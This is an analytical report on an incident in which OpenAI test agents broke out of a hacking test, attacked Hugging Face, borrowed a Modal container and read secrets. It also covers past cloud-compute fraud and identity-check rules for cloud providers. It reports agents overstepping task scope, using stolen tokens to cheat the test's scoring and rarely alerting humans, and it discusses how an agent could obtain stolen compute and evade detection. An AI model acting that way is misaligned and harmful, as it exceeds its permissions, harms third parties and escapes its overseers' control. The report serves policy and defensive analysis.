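| two accounts, read only | not described individually | exposed credentials, according to the July update |

If the first match is right, the July update was wrong or at least imprecise about Modal. The August report followed a longer investigation and agrees with Bubna's statement, so it is probably more accurate. OpenAI may have counted the container as an account because the agents used it like one. The confusion may also have come from a CyberGym key that the agents shared on the message board along with instructions for breaking into the application. The August report doesn't explain why they needed the key if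 the application required no login.

This difference matters because a person who logs in to a cloud account can usually start new machines and charge them to the owner. Someone who breaks into a container can use only what is in it, unless it also holds credentials for the account. The container on Modal held some e-mail credentials. One agent considered using them to request access to a private dataset from a researcher. It consulted the other agents first and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be social engineering. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report that the agents found a login for the customer's Modal account.

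### What the agents did not do

There is no sign that the agents rented a GPU. OpenAI's August report lists key events from 20 April to 20 July, timed to the minute, and no rental is among them. OpenAI doesn't explicitly rule one out, but the list includes events as small as the creation of a single user account, so a rental would probably have been included.

The agents do not seem to have opened any accounts of their own either. On 10 July some of them tried to register with Hugging Face, which rejected some as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had not seen any of the agents create an account. The agents would therefore probably have needed someone else's account to rent a GPU.

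OpenAI's report doesn't mention any payments by the agents, but their activity may still have cost other people money. Modal's customer was paying for the container, and no published figure shows how much the agents added to the bill. On 19 July, agents that had obtained credentials for OpenAI's own cloud account used them to create load balancers, which direct internet traffic to servers. Cloud providers normally charge for load balancers, so the agents had in effect ordered a paid cloud service on their developer's account, though not a GPU.

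The report doesn't mention any transfer of model weights either. Wijk and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the models stayed at OpenAI. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think an outside process ended the runs. Activity on the board then fell sharply, although any copies running on other companies' machines could have carried on.

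This evidence covers only the period up to 13 July, and the extent of the security breach was outside the investigators' remit. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The only evidence that no model weights left the company that day is that OpenAI doesn't report any leaving. OpenAI locked down the weights of the research models involved by 23 July.

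### From a staging container to a running model

A relay only receives requests and passes them on, which takes very little memory. By contrast, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs eight B300 GPUs, and its weights are about 2,100 times the size of the file that the agents fetched through Modal. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its research model, but describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading models. The research model would almost certainly need several data-centre GPUs too.

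An agent with full control of a container still has only the processors and memory that the customer's program requested, and it has a GPU only if the customer asked for one. CyberGym tests attacks on ordinary software, so its application has no obvious need for a GPU. But Modal rents out GPUs, so an agent with the customer's login might have been able to order some, up to the account's limit.

The agents could have put a scaffold in the container, but the research model ran only inside OpenAI, so they would have needed to keep a connection open to OpenAI's systems or get access to another model. OpenAI says they left scripts on outside machines, and that these scripts fetched instructions and sent back results. Such a script can keep running after the agents stop, but it can't plan new actions.

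Hugging Face's own systems offered more computing power than the container. The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site, and on 12 July they started new containers in two clusters connected to it. They could run programs of their choosing on these machines, but they used this access mainly to look for data and more credentials. OpenAI doesn't report any attempt to run a model there.

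The agents' reasoning suggests why. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, and 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. These figures are rough because the investigators didn't check the classifications in detail and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the records. But the figures fit what the agents did. The agents wanted outside machines so they could cheat on the test, and OpenAI was already paying for all the computing power they needed to think.

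### Why sign-up checks do not cover borrowed accounts

Modal's customer and the owner of the storage account had opened their accounts before the agents arrived, so a stricter know-your-customer check at sign-up would have made no difference. People who steal cloud credentials also avoid sign-up checks by using existing accounts. On 10 July, Hugging Face turned away agents that tried to register, but an agent found 14 exposed user tokens that same morning, and they worked.

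Someone else's account can also be more useful than a new one. It may come with a payment card, a record of paid bills and a GPU quota that the provider has already raised. An agent with the login could skip most of the steps that make renting a GPU hard for a new customer.

The provider can still notice unusual use, but it often can't tell what use the owner intended. CyberGym's application exists to run attack code, so strange commands inside its container would have looked fairly normal. Hugging Face, the target of the attack, contacted Modal on 13 July to have the agents locked out, about four days after they first ran code in the container. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe Modal or its customer noticing the agents before then.

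Unexpected charges are more likely to alert a customer to a stolen GPU than to a stolen relay. Relaying requests for four days might add very little to the customer's bill, but using eight B300 GPUs for four days would add $5,453 at the cheapest on-demand price from October 2026, or $13,670 at AWS. The customer still has to see the charge in time. The person whose agent tried to scan DN42 noticed a large bill after about a day, but a company that spends millions on cloud services might take much longer to notice a charge that size. The owner of the storage account at Organization 1 probably had even less to notice. OpenAI's investigators identified the account as the agents' staging area and began having the files removed on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

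OpenAI was better placed to notice than any of the cloud companies because it could read the agents' reasoning. It also had earlier warnings. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents probing OpenAI's internal network. Staff who investigated found the message board but advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' traffic knocked out the package store. OpenAI repaired it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, the day before agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

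OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such monitoring helps only when the developer is running the model. If someone ran an open-weight agent on their own hardware and it used someone else's cloud account, the cloud provider would see the account's traffic and processor use but not the agent's reasoning.

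Identity checks can still help after someone notices a problem, because the provider knows whom to call. If the agent is using someone else's account, the account holder is a victim who may know nothing about the agent. A provider could also ask for proof of identity again before filling an unusually large GPU order. This might stop an agent that had only a stolen token, but it would inconvenience legitimate customers who automate their rentals.

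### How far the test conditions explain the behaviour

OpenAI had set up the test to measure its models' maximum capabilities. It turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests and ran the models with reduced refusals and without its products' system prompts. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with more safeguards.

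These conditions probably made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and system prompt from its products. If participation had fallen in proportion, there would have been about 7 attackers instead of 700. There might have been even fewer, since most of the agents joined an attack that others had started, though one agent can be enough to find a working credential.

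In attacking Hugging Face, the agents went beyond their instructions, which allowed them to use only the flaw named in the task. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that this was out of scope, and one justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts very rarely changed what an agent did. In about 1,300 transcripts, they found three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of an agent trying to do so.

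The hacking task also can't explain an incident on 13 May, when an agent in a training run couldn't find a protein database file it needed. The agent was allowed to use the internet, and it looked for the file on Hugging Face using a token that someone had exposed. Like the model that took test tokens in June, it couldn't complete its task with what it had been given. An agent that needed a GPU it didn't have might search for exposed cloud keys in the same way.

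## How people have obtained cloud compute by fraud

Criminals had used exposed credentials for years before the OpenAI agents did so in July 2026. People have taken millions of dollars' worth of cloud compute without paying, by opening accounts in false names or breaking into other people's accounts. In the best-documented cases, they used it to mine cryptocurrency. Court records and security reports show how much compute they got, how long they kept it and what stopped them, which gives a rough idea of what an AI agent could get the same way.

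Two prosecutions provide the most exact figures. Both involved unusually large frauds, so the figures are better evidence of how much fraud can yield than of the typical amount.

### Ho Jun Jia and a stolen identity

In 2017 Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean in his twenties, forged US driving licences for users of a dark web forum. In return he got the personal data of 70 people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024). One was Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the video game company Riot Games. Ho took control of Merrill's online credit card account and opened cloud accounts in his name.

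The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two including Riot Games co-founder* (2022) reports that Ho bought about US$5.2 million of services from AWS between November 2017 and January 2018, and about US$250,000 more from Google. He persuaded AWS to keep supplying him after he left a US$1.8 million bill unpaid. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* (2019) alleges that he also talked providers into higher limits and deferred billing, and that he was briefly one of AWS's largest users by data volume. Merrill's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud, and the providers later refunded the money.

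AWS suspended the account in January 2018, after repeated e-mails to "Merrill" brought no payment. By March, Ho had mined 1,468 units of the cryptocurrency ether. He sold 203 of them for about S$350,000, or roughly US$250,000. At the same average price, all 1,468 would have sold for about US$1.8 million, a third of what the compute cost.

Singapore police arrested Ho in September 2019, about 20 months after AWS cut him off. In June 2022 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison on 12 charges, including unauthorised computer access and drug offences, so the sentence isn't a good guide to the penalty for cloud fraud alone.

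### Charles Parks and the training company

In *United States v. Charles O. Parks III*, a Nebraska man admitted defrauding two well-known cloud providers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, Parks took more than $3.5 million worth of compute between January and August 2021 and used it to mine nearly $1 million worth of cryptocurrency.

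Parks got accounts without stealing a rich man's identity, by registering them under various names and through his own companies, including MultiMillionaire LLC. He told one provider that he was building an online training company and wanted "to serve 10,000 students simultaneously", but he had no such company and no students. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), he also persuaded the providers to defer his bills and deflected their questions about his unpaid balances and suspicious usage.

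The indictment, quoted by the journalist Toulas, alleges that Parks repeatedly asked one provider for access to expensive GPU instances and launched tens of thousands of them. According to The Record, prosecutors also alleged that he had five accounts at one company, and that he was twice using another account within a day of the company suspending one for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity".

Police arrested Parks in April 2024, about 32 months after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. He also had to give up $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz.

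These sums would rent a lot of compute for an AI agent. AWS's October 2026 list price for a machine with eight B300 GPUs is $102,528 a month. At that price, the amount Ho took from AWS would rent about 17 machines for three months, and Parks's $3.5 million would rent about four for eight months. Each machine can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and at the rate Spheron measured, 17 of them could serve about 1,100 simultaneous requests.

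But both frauds are old, and providers may have become harder to fool since 2021. Both men also depended on providers that bill after use.

### PurpleUrchin and the free accounts

Another group, which the security company Sysdig named PurpleUrchin, exploited free trials by opening accounts automatically and using them for mining. Sysdig had found about 3,000 accounts when it described the operation in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022). A few months later, Unit 42, part of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, put the total above 130,000 in *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, with more than 100,000 of them at one hosting company, Heroku. At its peak in November 2022, the group was opening three to five accounts a minute on the code-hosting site GitHub.

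Morin estimated that the group would need several thousand free GitHub accounts to earn $137, using computing that would have cost a paying customer about $103,000. Morin also estimated that each free account cost GitHub $15 a month, so the group would have made about two cents from each account's monthly allowance. These estimates come from price lists, not the group's financial records, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for the operation to be as profitable as Parks's.

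The group also left bills unpaid on some accounts, probably after registering them with stolen or invented card details. One of the largest balances Unit 42 found was $190, but its researchers suspected that others were much larger, given the size of the operation.

| | Ho | Parks | PurpleUrchin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active period | late 2017 to early 2018 | January to August 2021 | traced back to August 2019 |
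| Main deception | a real person's identity and card | invented business needs | automated sign-ups |
| Compute taken | about US$5.4 million | over $3.5 million | no total published |
| Coins mined per dollar of compute | about 34 cents, at the price Ho got | about 28 cents | about 0.1 cents |
| Prison sentence | 10 years, including other crimes | 1 year and 1 day | operators not named |

These accounts would be even less useful to an agent trying to run a model than to a miner. Mining divides into small independent pieces, so a thousand weak machines can do as much as one strong one, but a large language model can't be split up that way. The free GitHub accounts offered two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, half of what even a compressed Qwen3-32B needs for its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro couldn't be run on any number of such accounts.

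A scaffold would fit on one account, but each account ran for only about 33 hours a month, so the agent would need about 22 accounts to keep it running continuously. Paying for a server instead would cost only a few dollars.

Abuse of this kind can also lead a provider to end its free plans for everyone. Heroku announced in *Next Chapter* (2022) that it would phase out its free plans and delete inactive accounts. It said its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse of those plans.

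### Stolen credentials and what thieves do with them

Reports differ widely on how often intruders use other people's cloud accounts for mining. An early Google report found that 86% of compromised instances on its cloud were mining cryptocurrency, according to Digital Money Box's *Google Alerts Users About Malicious Actors Using Cloud for Cryptocurrency Mining*. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, found that data theft was a goal in 73% of incidents, while intruders hijacked cloud resources to support further attacks in only 5%. Its examples of such hijacking are phishing pages and fraudulent text messages, not mining.

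These figures don't show that mining has nearly disappeared, because they count different things. The 86% refers to hacked machines on Google's own cloud, while the 5% refers to incidents that Google's security consultants investigated across many providers. Companies call in consultants when someone has stolen their customer records, but many would just delete a mining program. The newer report also describes several attacks in which intruders installed miners on Google's cloud.

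The same difference affects the figures on credentials. Identity problems played a part in 83% of the consultants' cases, but that category includes phishing and misuse of a partner company's access as well as stolen passwords and keys. Stolen credentials, narrowly defined, accounted for 21%. On Google's own cloud, intruders used weak or missing credentials in 47.1% of intrusions in the first half of 2025 and 27.2% in the second, when software flaws became the more common way in. An agent looking for compute would therefore have at least two common routes into other people's accounts, and agents have become good at finding software flaws.

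Abuse can start quickly. Google Cloud saw attackers installing miners about 48 hours after the public disclosure of a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that attempts to exploit an exposed AI service begin within hours of the service appearing in internet scan results. *Defending against autonomous, AI agent exploits* (Desai, 2026) describes an AI-driven attack on an AWS customer, first reported by Sysdig, that went from first access to administrator privileges in less than ten minutes. The attacker wanted the customer's access to AI models.

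There is less evidence on how quickly providers stop the abuse, and the known cases vary widely. PurpleUrchin used each of its GitHub projects for only a day or two, though Morin couldn't tell whether GitHub removed them or the group deleted them itself. Ho's AWS account lasted up to three months.

A stolen key may also work for years if nobody replaces it. In late 2025 an intruder got into one organisation with AWS keys that Google Cloud suspects were first exposed in a 2022 breach at a password management company. An agent that found such a key could use it until someone noticed the activity or the charges.

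### The malicious agent of October 2026

In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an AI agent that criminals had built to use other people's models and machines without permission. According to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), the agent looks for AI services that their owners left open to the internet and uses one of them as its own model. It has instructions to then scan for targets, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Security researchers call the theft of model access "LLMjacking".

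This is almost purely a scaffold. The operators supply the instructions and about 74 tools, but use strangers' models for the reasoning. Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that using a stranger's model saves the operators money, hides them and avoids the account bans that a model company would impose.

Symantec found the agent with a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, the operators' software sent its full instructions to the decoy, apparently treating it as a real model. A day later, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a script for installing mining software. The honeypot recorded both requests and ran neither. Symantec therefore showed what the operators wanted the agent to do, but not that it had ever mined a coin or come close to the 100,000-step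 limit in its prompt.

Other decoys caught similar activity. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) reports that between March and May, three operators used the company's exposed AI servers to power hacking tools and an agent. Sysdig (2026) observed another attacker doing this on 12 June, and cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models. These servers offer free access to models, but probably not to good ones, because people mostly use Ollama to run small models on ordinary hardware. An agent that depends on such a server also loses access to its model whenever the owner adds a password or turns the computer off.

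People launched all of these tools and gave them their criminal goals, so the tools are not evidence that an agent would seek stolen compute on its own. But an agent that had already decided to take compute could use the same method to get model access without a wallet, a card or an account.

### What an agent could do better or worse than a person

An agent can try many providers at once and work through the night, but the PurpleUrchin case shows that this may help little. In 2022, the group was already opening several accounts a minute with ordinary scripts and no language model. It was limited by the value of the accounts rather than by how fast it could open them. Speed matters more after a break-in, when an agent could start using a stolen account within minutes and use more compute before anyone reacted.

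In the large frauds, Ho and Parks got millions of dollars of compute by persuading providers to raise their limits and wait for payment. AWS was chasing "Merrill" by e-mail, and Parks's story about 10,000 students is the kind a language model can write in seconds. Ho was posing as Merrill and, like an agent, could not have shown AWS a matching face. Where providers decide about limits and late payment in writing, an agent could probably do about as well as Ho and Parks did.

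An AI agent would do worse when it needed something to back up its story. Ho had a real person's credit card account, and Parks had companies and bank accounts. An agent has no legal identity, so it would have to steal one or find a person willing to lend theirs. Google Cloud reports that criminals paid outside contractors for access to the contractors' client organisations, and an agent with money could make similar offers. But accomplices cost money and can report the agent, cheat it or get caught.

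An agent may also find it harder to avoid detection. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a hacking campaign that Unit 42 analysed in July 2026. The agent exposed the whole operation to anyone who looked by starting a file server in its own home directory, a mistake a careful human criminal would be unlikely to make.

On the other hand, an agent that wanted compute for itself would waste much less of it. Parks needed $3.5 million of compute to make nearly $1 million, whereas an agent running a model on stolen GPUs would get full use of them. It also wouldn't have to convert cryptocurrency into dollars. Singapore police searched financial records and bank accounts for signs of Ho's activity, and an agent that never cashed out would leave less such evidence.

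The threat of prison may deter whoever launches the software, but not the software itself. In both prosecutions, the arrest came more than a year and a half after the fraud had ended, so it didn't cut off the compute.

### How fraud ends

This kind of fraud usually ends because the bills go unpaid. A provider that bills monthly will normally discover within about one billing cycle that a new customer isn't paying, and can then shut down the machines. Ho and Parks lasted longer because they negotiated for more time, and Parks also because he kept opening accounts. A stolen account can also last longer if its owner pays the bills without checking them, as Merrill's staff did at first, but few owners would take long to notice the cost of running a leading open model.

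Fraud is therefore much better for getting a short burst of compute than a lasting supply. A burst could still be dangerous, because an agent with 17 large machines could do a lot in three months. But to run for a year on accounts that each lasted a month, an agent would need 12 accounts, all with a large GPU quota. Opening these accounts would be harder than moving the model between them. Each would need a new name, means of payment and plausible reason for wanting so many GPUs, and each unpaid bill would give the provider more information for recognising the agent.

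## Identity checks on cloud customers: the 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule

Cloud providers largely decide for themselves how carefully to check a new customer's identity. US law requires banks to identify their customers, but it seems to put no such general duty on companies that rent out computers. In January 2024 the US government proposed one for foreign customers only, but it seems never to have finished the rule. In November 2026 it adopted a different rule, which requires overseas data centres to find out whether they are selling large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Both rules concern foreign people and companies, so their effect on an AI agent depends on how well their definitions fit it.

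### The 2024 proposal

The proposal began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. It told the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The aim was to stop foreign hackers from using American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added that foreign resellers of American cloud services should make the same checks, and that providers should report foreigners who might be training powerful models. The department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) combined the requirements of both orders.

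The 2024 proposal would have covered any service that provides processing, storage or networks and lets customers run software of their choice. This included small virtual servers, whole physical machines and free trials. It set no minimum size, so the same rule would have applied to an agent renting a $5 server for its scaffold as to one renting eight GPUs.

Each provider would have had to write a "customer identification program" suited to its size and risks. The provider would first have had to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If all of them were US persons, the provider would not have had to do anything more.

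The proposal required the provider to collect a foreign customer's name, address, e-mail address, telephone number and the place where the customer would use the service. The provider also had to record how the customer paid and the internet addresses from which the customer managed the account. Customers could pay in cryptocurrency, but the provider had to note the wallet. The provider had to verify the customer's identity before opening the account, using documents, other methods or both. Its procedures had to give it "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", but the proposal didn't require a passport or a photograph.

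Providers would also have had to plan for failed checks by deciding when to refuse an account, when to close one, and what a customer could do in the meantime, for instance under restricted permissions or closer monitoring. According to the law firm DWT, they would have sent the department a yearly report that included how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer and how often they had refused an account. A violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

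The proposal would separately have required providers to tell the department when they knew that a transaction with a foreign person could result in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. The department planned to define the technical conditions for such a model later. An agent that rents GPUs to keep itself running would mostly be using a finished model, which would not have triggered a report.

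Under the proposal's definitions, a customer had to be a natural person or an organisation, so an AI agent could not be one. A provider dealing with an agent would have had to look for the person or organisation behind it. If there was none, the provider could not have formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. On paper, the proposal would therefore have given providers grounds to turn away an ownerless agent that admitted what it was. An agent that claimed to be an American would have been harder to screen out, because the proposal required only "reasonable due diligence" on such claims.

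The proposal was still unfinished in March 2025. By then Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, which had been the basis for the reports on training. The 2021 order was Trump's own and didn't depend on Biden's, so the department could presumably still adopt the identity checks, though it is unclear whether it plans to.

### Objections from the industry

The most detailed criticism came from the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, cloud providers and domain registries. It asked the department to withdraw the proposal.

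The coalition's best argument is that a rule for foreign customers would end up applying to everyone, because anyone on the internet might be foreign and a provider can only be sure who is American by checking everybody. The proposal partly supports this argument, since it requires diligence on people who say they are American. The coalition also complained that the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to include blogging platforms and online storage, which would have brought many ordinary internet users under the checks.

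The cost of a check depends on what it involves. The department estimated 20 minutes and $39 for each review. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each one. The comparison is unfair to the department because banks also look into matters such as the source of a client's wealth, while the proposal mainly required providers to identify the customer. But even $39 is a lot for a small account. A free GitHub account of the kind the PurpleUrchin group exploited cost its provider about $15 a month, so one check would have cost more than two months of service. Providers would probably have ended many free trials as a result.

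The cost objection is much weaker for large GPU rentals. A machine that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro costs roughly $41,000 for the first month. A $39 check would add about 0.1% to that bill, and even the most expensive bank review would add only 11%.

Small providers also feared legal uncertainty. The proposal offered flexibility by letting providers fit their programs to their size and letting companies that only resold another provider's service adopt that provider's program. The coalition thought this flexibility was part of the problem. It argued that without a clear minimum that the government would accept, large companies would collect too much data as a precaution, while small ones would never know whether they were complying.

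The coalition warned of "wide dragnets for personal information" and said the government should not make everyone get a licence to use the internet. It expected some customers to leave for foreign providers and others to give up services that protect them, such as proxies. The proposal required providers to limit access to the records, with encryption or other methods. Still, a small hosting company with thousands of copies of identity documents would be an attractive target for thieves, who could use the documents to pass other companies' checks.

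The coalition also argued that the checks wouldn't work. It quoted a September 2023 report by a committee that advises the president on telecommunications, which found that such checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign criminals and might cause friction with allies. The department believed that many providers were already taking many of the proposed steps, according to DWT. If so, the rule would probably cost them less but also be less useful. The proposal offered an exemption to providers that followed good security practices to deter abuse, which is close to what the coalition wanted instead of the rule.

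The known frauds suggest that the committee was right about some criminals and wrong about others. Charles Parks was from Nebraska, so the rule would not have applied to him. Ho Jun Jia was a Singaporean posing as an American, so the outcome would have depended on how closely AWS checked his claim to be Marc Merrill. The PurpleUrchin group would have had a much harder time, because it could hardly have produced a convincing identity for every account it opened. Identity checks are much better at preventing bulk automated sign-ups than at stopping one careful impostor, and an agent that needs only one account is in the impostor's position.

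### The 2026 rule on remote access

The rule the government did adopt comes from export control law. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Department of Commerce, has restricted sales of advanced chips and the computers that contain them, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). But a Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could still rent them in another country. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion in which the bureau concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. The bureau confirmed that view in 2014.

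The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows the gap. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. The bureau will decide on each application individually.

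A data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers also needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese companies on a large scale. Data centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products for an online shop's customers.

Chip exporters and data centres must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on whether people in the listed countries own them directly or indirectly. This is a kind of know-your-customer check that focuses mainly on where the customer's owners are. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security had taken a similar approach to chips sold to China itself, agreeing to consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, under conditions that include the buyer checking its own customers.

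The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as a message to the Chinese Communist Party.

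### Twelve million points

The rule applies only above a threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Wiley's alert both give as 12,000,000 points of "total processing performance". A chip's score is

total processing performance = operations per second (in trillions) × length of each number in bits.

Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two operations. The bit length is in the formula because a chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, which would otherwise double its score. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

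989 × 16 = 15,824 points.

On 8-bit numbers it does about 1,979 trillion, which comes to almost the same score. The threshold therefore corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s,

or about 95 machines with eight GPUs each. At the index price of $2.74 an hour, renting them would cost about $1.5 million a month.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's figures for the B300, which differ somewhat between versions, give roughly 54,000 to 60,000 points per chip, so reaching the threshold takes 200 to 222 chips, or 25 to 28 machines. The single machine that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro has at most 480,000 points, 4% of the threshold. The amount of Ho's unpaid AWS bill would cover three months' rent on 17 such machines, which together would still be below the threshold.

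The threshold applies to a data centre's total, and an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between sites. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up the computing of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as one system. A large operator therefore has some reason to ask even small customers whether they have a Chinese parent company, since their rentals could count towards the total. The threshold may also change. The rule is "interim final", meaning it is in force while the bureau takes comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster single out the threshold as a subject for companies to comment on.

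### Which cases the rules would reach

If both rules had been in force at the time, they would have done little in most of the cases that resemble an agent renting or taking compute:

| Case | 2024 proposal | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign customer rents a small server from an American host | identity check before the account opens | no effect |
| Ho, a Singaporean posing as an American | depends on how well the provider checks his claim | no effect |
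| Parks, an American | exempt | no effect |
| OpenAI's agents use another customer's container | no new account to check | no effect |
| An agent with no owner rents eight B300s | no valid customer, if the provider finds out | no effect |
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in an overseas data centre | identity check, if the seller is American or resells an American service | licence required |

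Whether the 2026 rule applies doesn't depend on who or what operates the rented machines, or on where the model was developed. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, but an American customer can rent GPUs and run it without coming under the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including an export category that could have been used to control AI model weights. The government had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

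The rule could still affect an agent indirectly. Data centres that have to ask about ownership will need staff and forms for it, and a customer that can't name its owners will stand out more. But the companies with the most reason to ask are those that sell hundreds of GPUs at a time, and a marketplace host with a few spare machines is far below the threshold.

### What an identity check can establish

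A provider that checks a customer's identity learns, at best, that a certain person exists and agreed to open the account, but not whether that person is making the decisions. The owner of the DN42 agent might well have passed any check AWS made, even though the agent chose the machines.

Investigators face a similar problem when criminals hide behind companies, so they look for a company's beneficial owners, the people who control it. The 2024 proposal borrowed this idea and counted only individuals as beneficial owners. If someone had set up a company and let an agent run it, the provider would have correctly recorded that person's name, but not the agent's role.

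The proposal called for periodic verification, but repeating the check wouldn't help much, because it would only confirm that the customer's details were still accurate. It wouldn't show whether the customer was still monitoring the account. The record of internet addresses might reveal that commands were coming from a server at all hours, but the same is true of many ordinary customers, who write programs to manage their machines.

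A verified name still gives the police somewhere to start, and it may discourage people from lending their identity to an agent if they would have to answer for its actions. How long the name stays useful depends on how long providers keep their records. The proposal required them to do so for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Police arrested Parks about 32 months after his scheme ended. By then, a provider following only that minimum could have deleted his records, unless investigators had already asked for them.

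### Proposals for compute providers and for agents

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed checks that fit AI better than either rule. They wanted the US government to require compute providers to run a know-your-customer scheme for the largest AI projects. Providers would identify customers above a threshold of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's computing power or cut it off at any time, while an exported chip is hard to get back.

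Someone trying to stop an agent running on rented GPUs would need the power to cut off a customer, but the threshold is difficult to set. Egan and Heim wanted it high enough to spare everyone except developers of the most advanced models, because the burden of checking smaller customers outweighs the benefit for that purpose. Training such a model takes many thousands of GPUs, but eight can be enough to run one. A threshold that caught every rental of eight B300s would be about 4% of the one in the 2026 rule, and it would affect many start-ups and university laboratories. That burden may be acceptable, since customers who spend $40,000 a month can afford a check. Even this lower threshold would miss a small model on a single H100, which has 0.13% of the points in the 2026 threshold, or a scaffold on a server with no GPU.

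A second proposal, suggested by Alan Chan and colleagues in 2024, would identify the agent as well as its owner. Each running copy of an AI system would have an identifier, somewhat like an aircraft's registration number. Anyone dealing with an agent could use its identifier to look up information such as whom to contact if it malfunctions. A cloud provider could then accept orders from agents openly, set lower limits for them and call the responsible person when something looked wrong. Identifiers would also give honest agents the stable identity they lack when they sign up for services.

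An agent acting against its owner's wishes would have no reason to show its identifier, and anyone running an open-weight model could omit it. Identifiers would restrain these agents only if sellers refused agents without them, and sellers would first have to distinguish those agents from people. Agents can also steal identifiers, as they stole access tokens in the Hugging Face incident, unless each identifier works on only one machine. Some owners, such as Roland Bewick, also don't want their agents tied to their identity.

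Identifiers might still help providers decide which accounts to check. If most legitimate agents carried one, a provider could look more closely at accounts that behaved like software but had none. However, providers competing for customers would be tempted to skip these checks unless the law required them.

An identity check before each large GPU order would hinder an agent with a stolen token. It would also show that a person was present when the spending began, which a check at sign-up can't do. It would be less useful against an agent whose owner trusts it too much.

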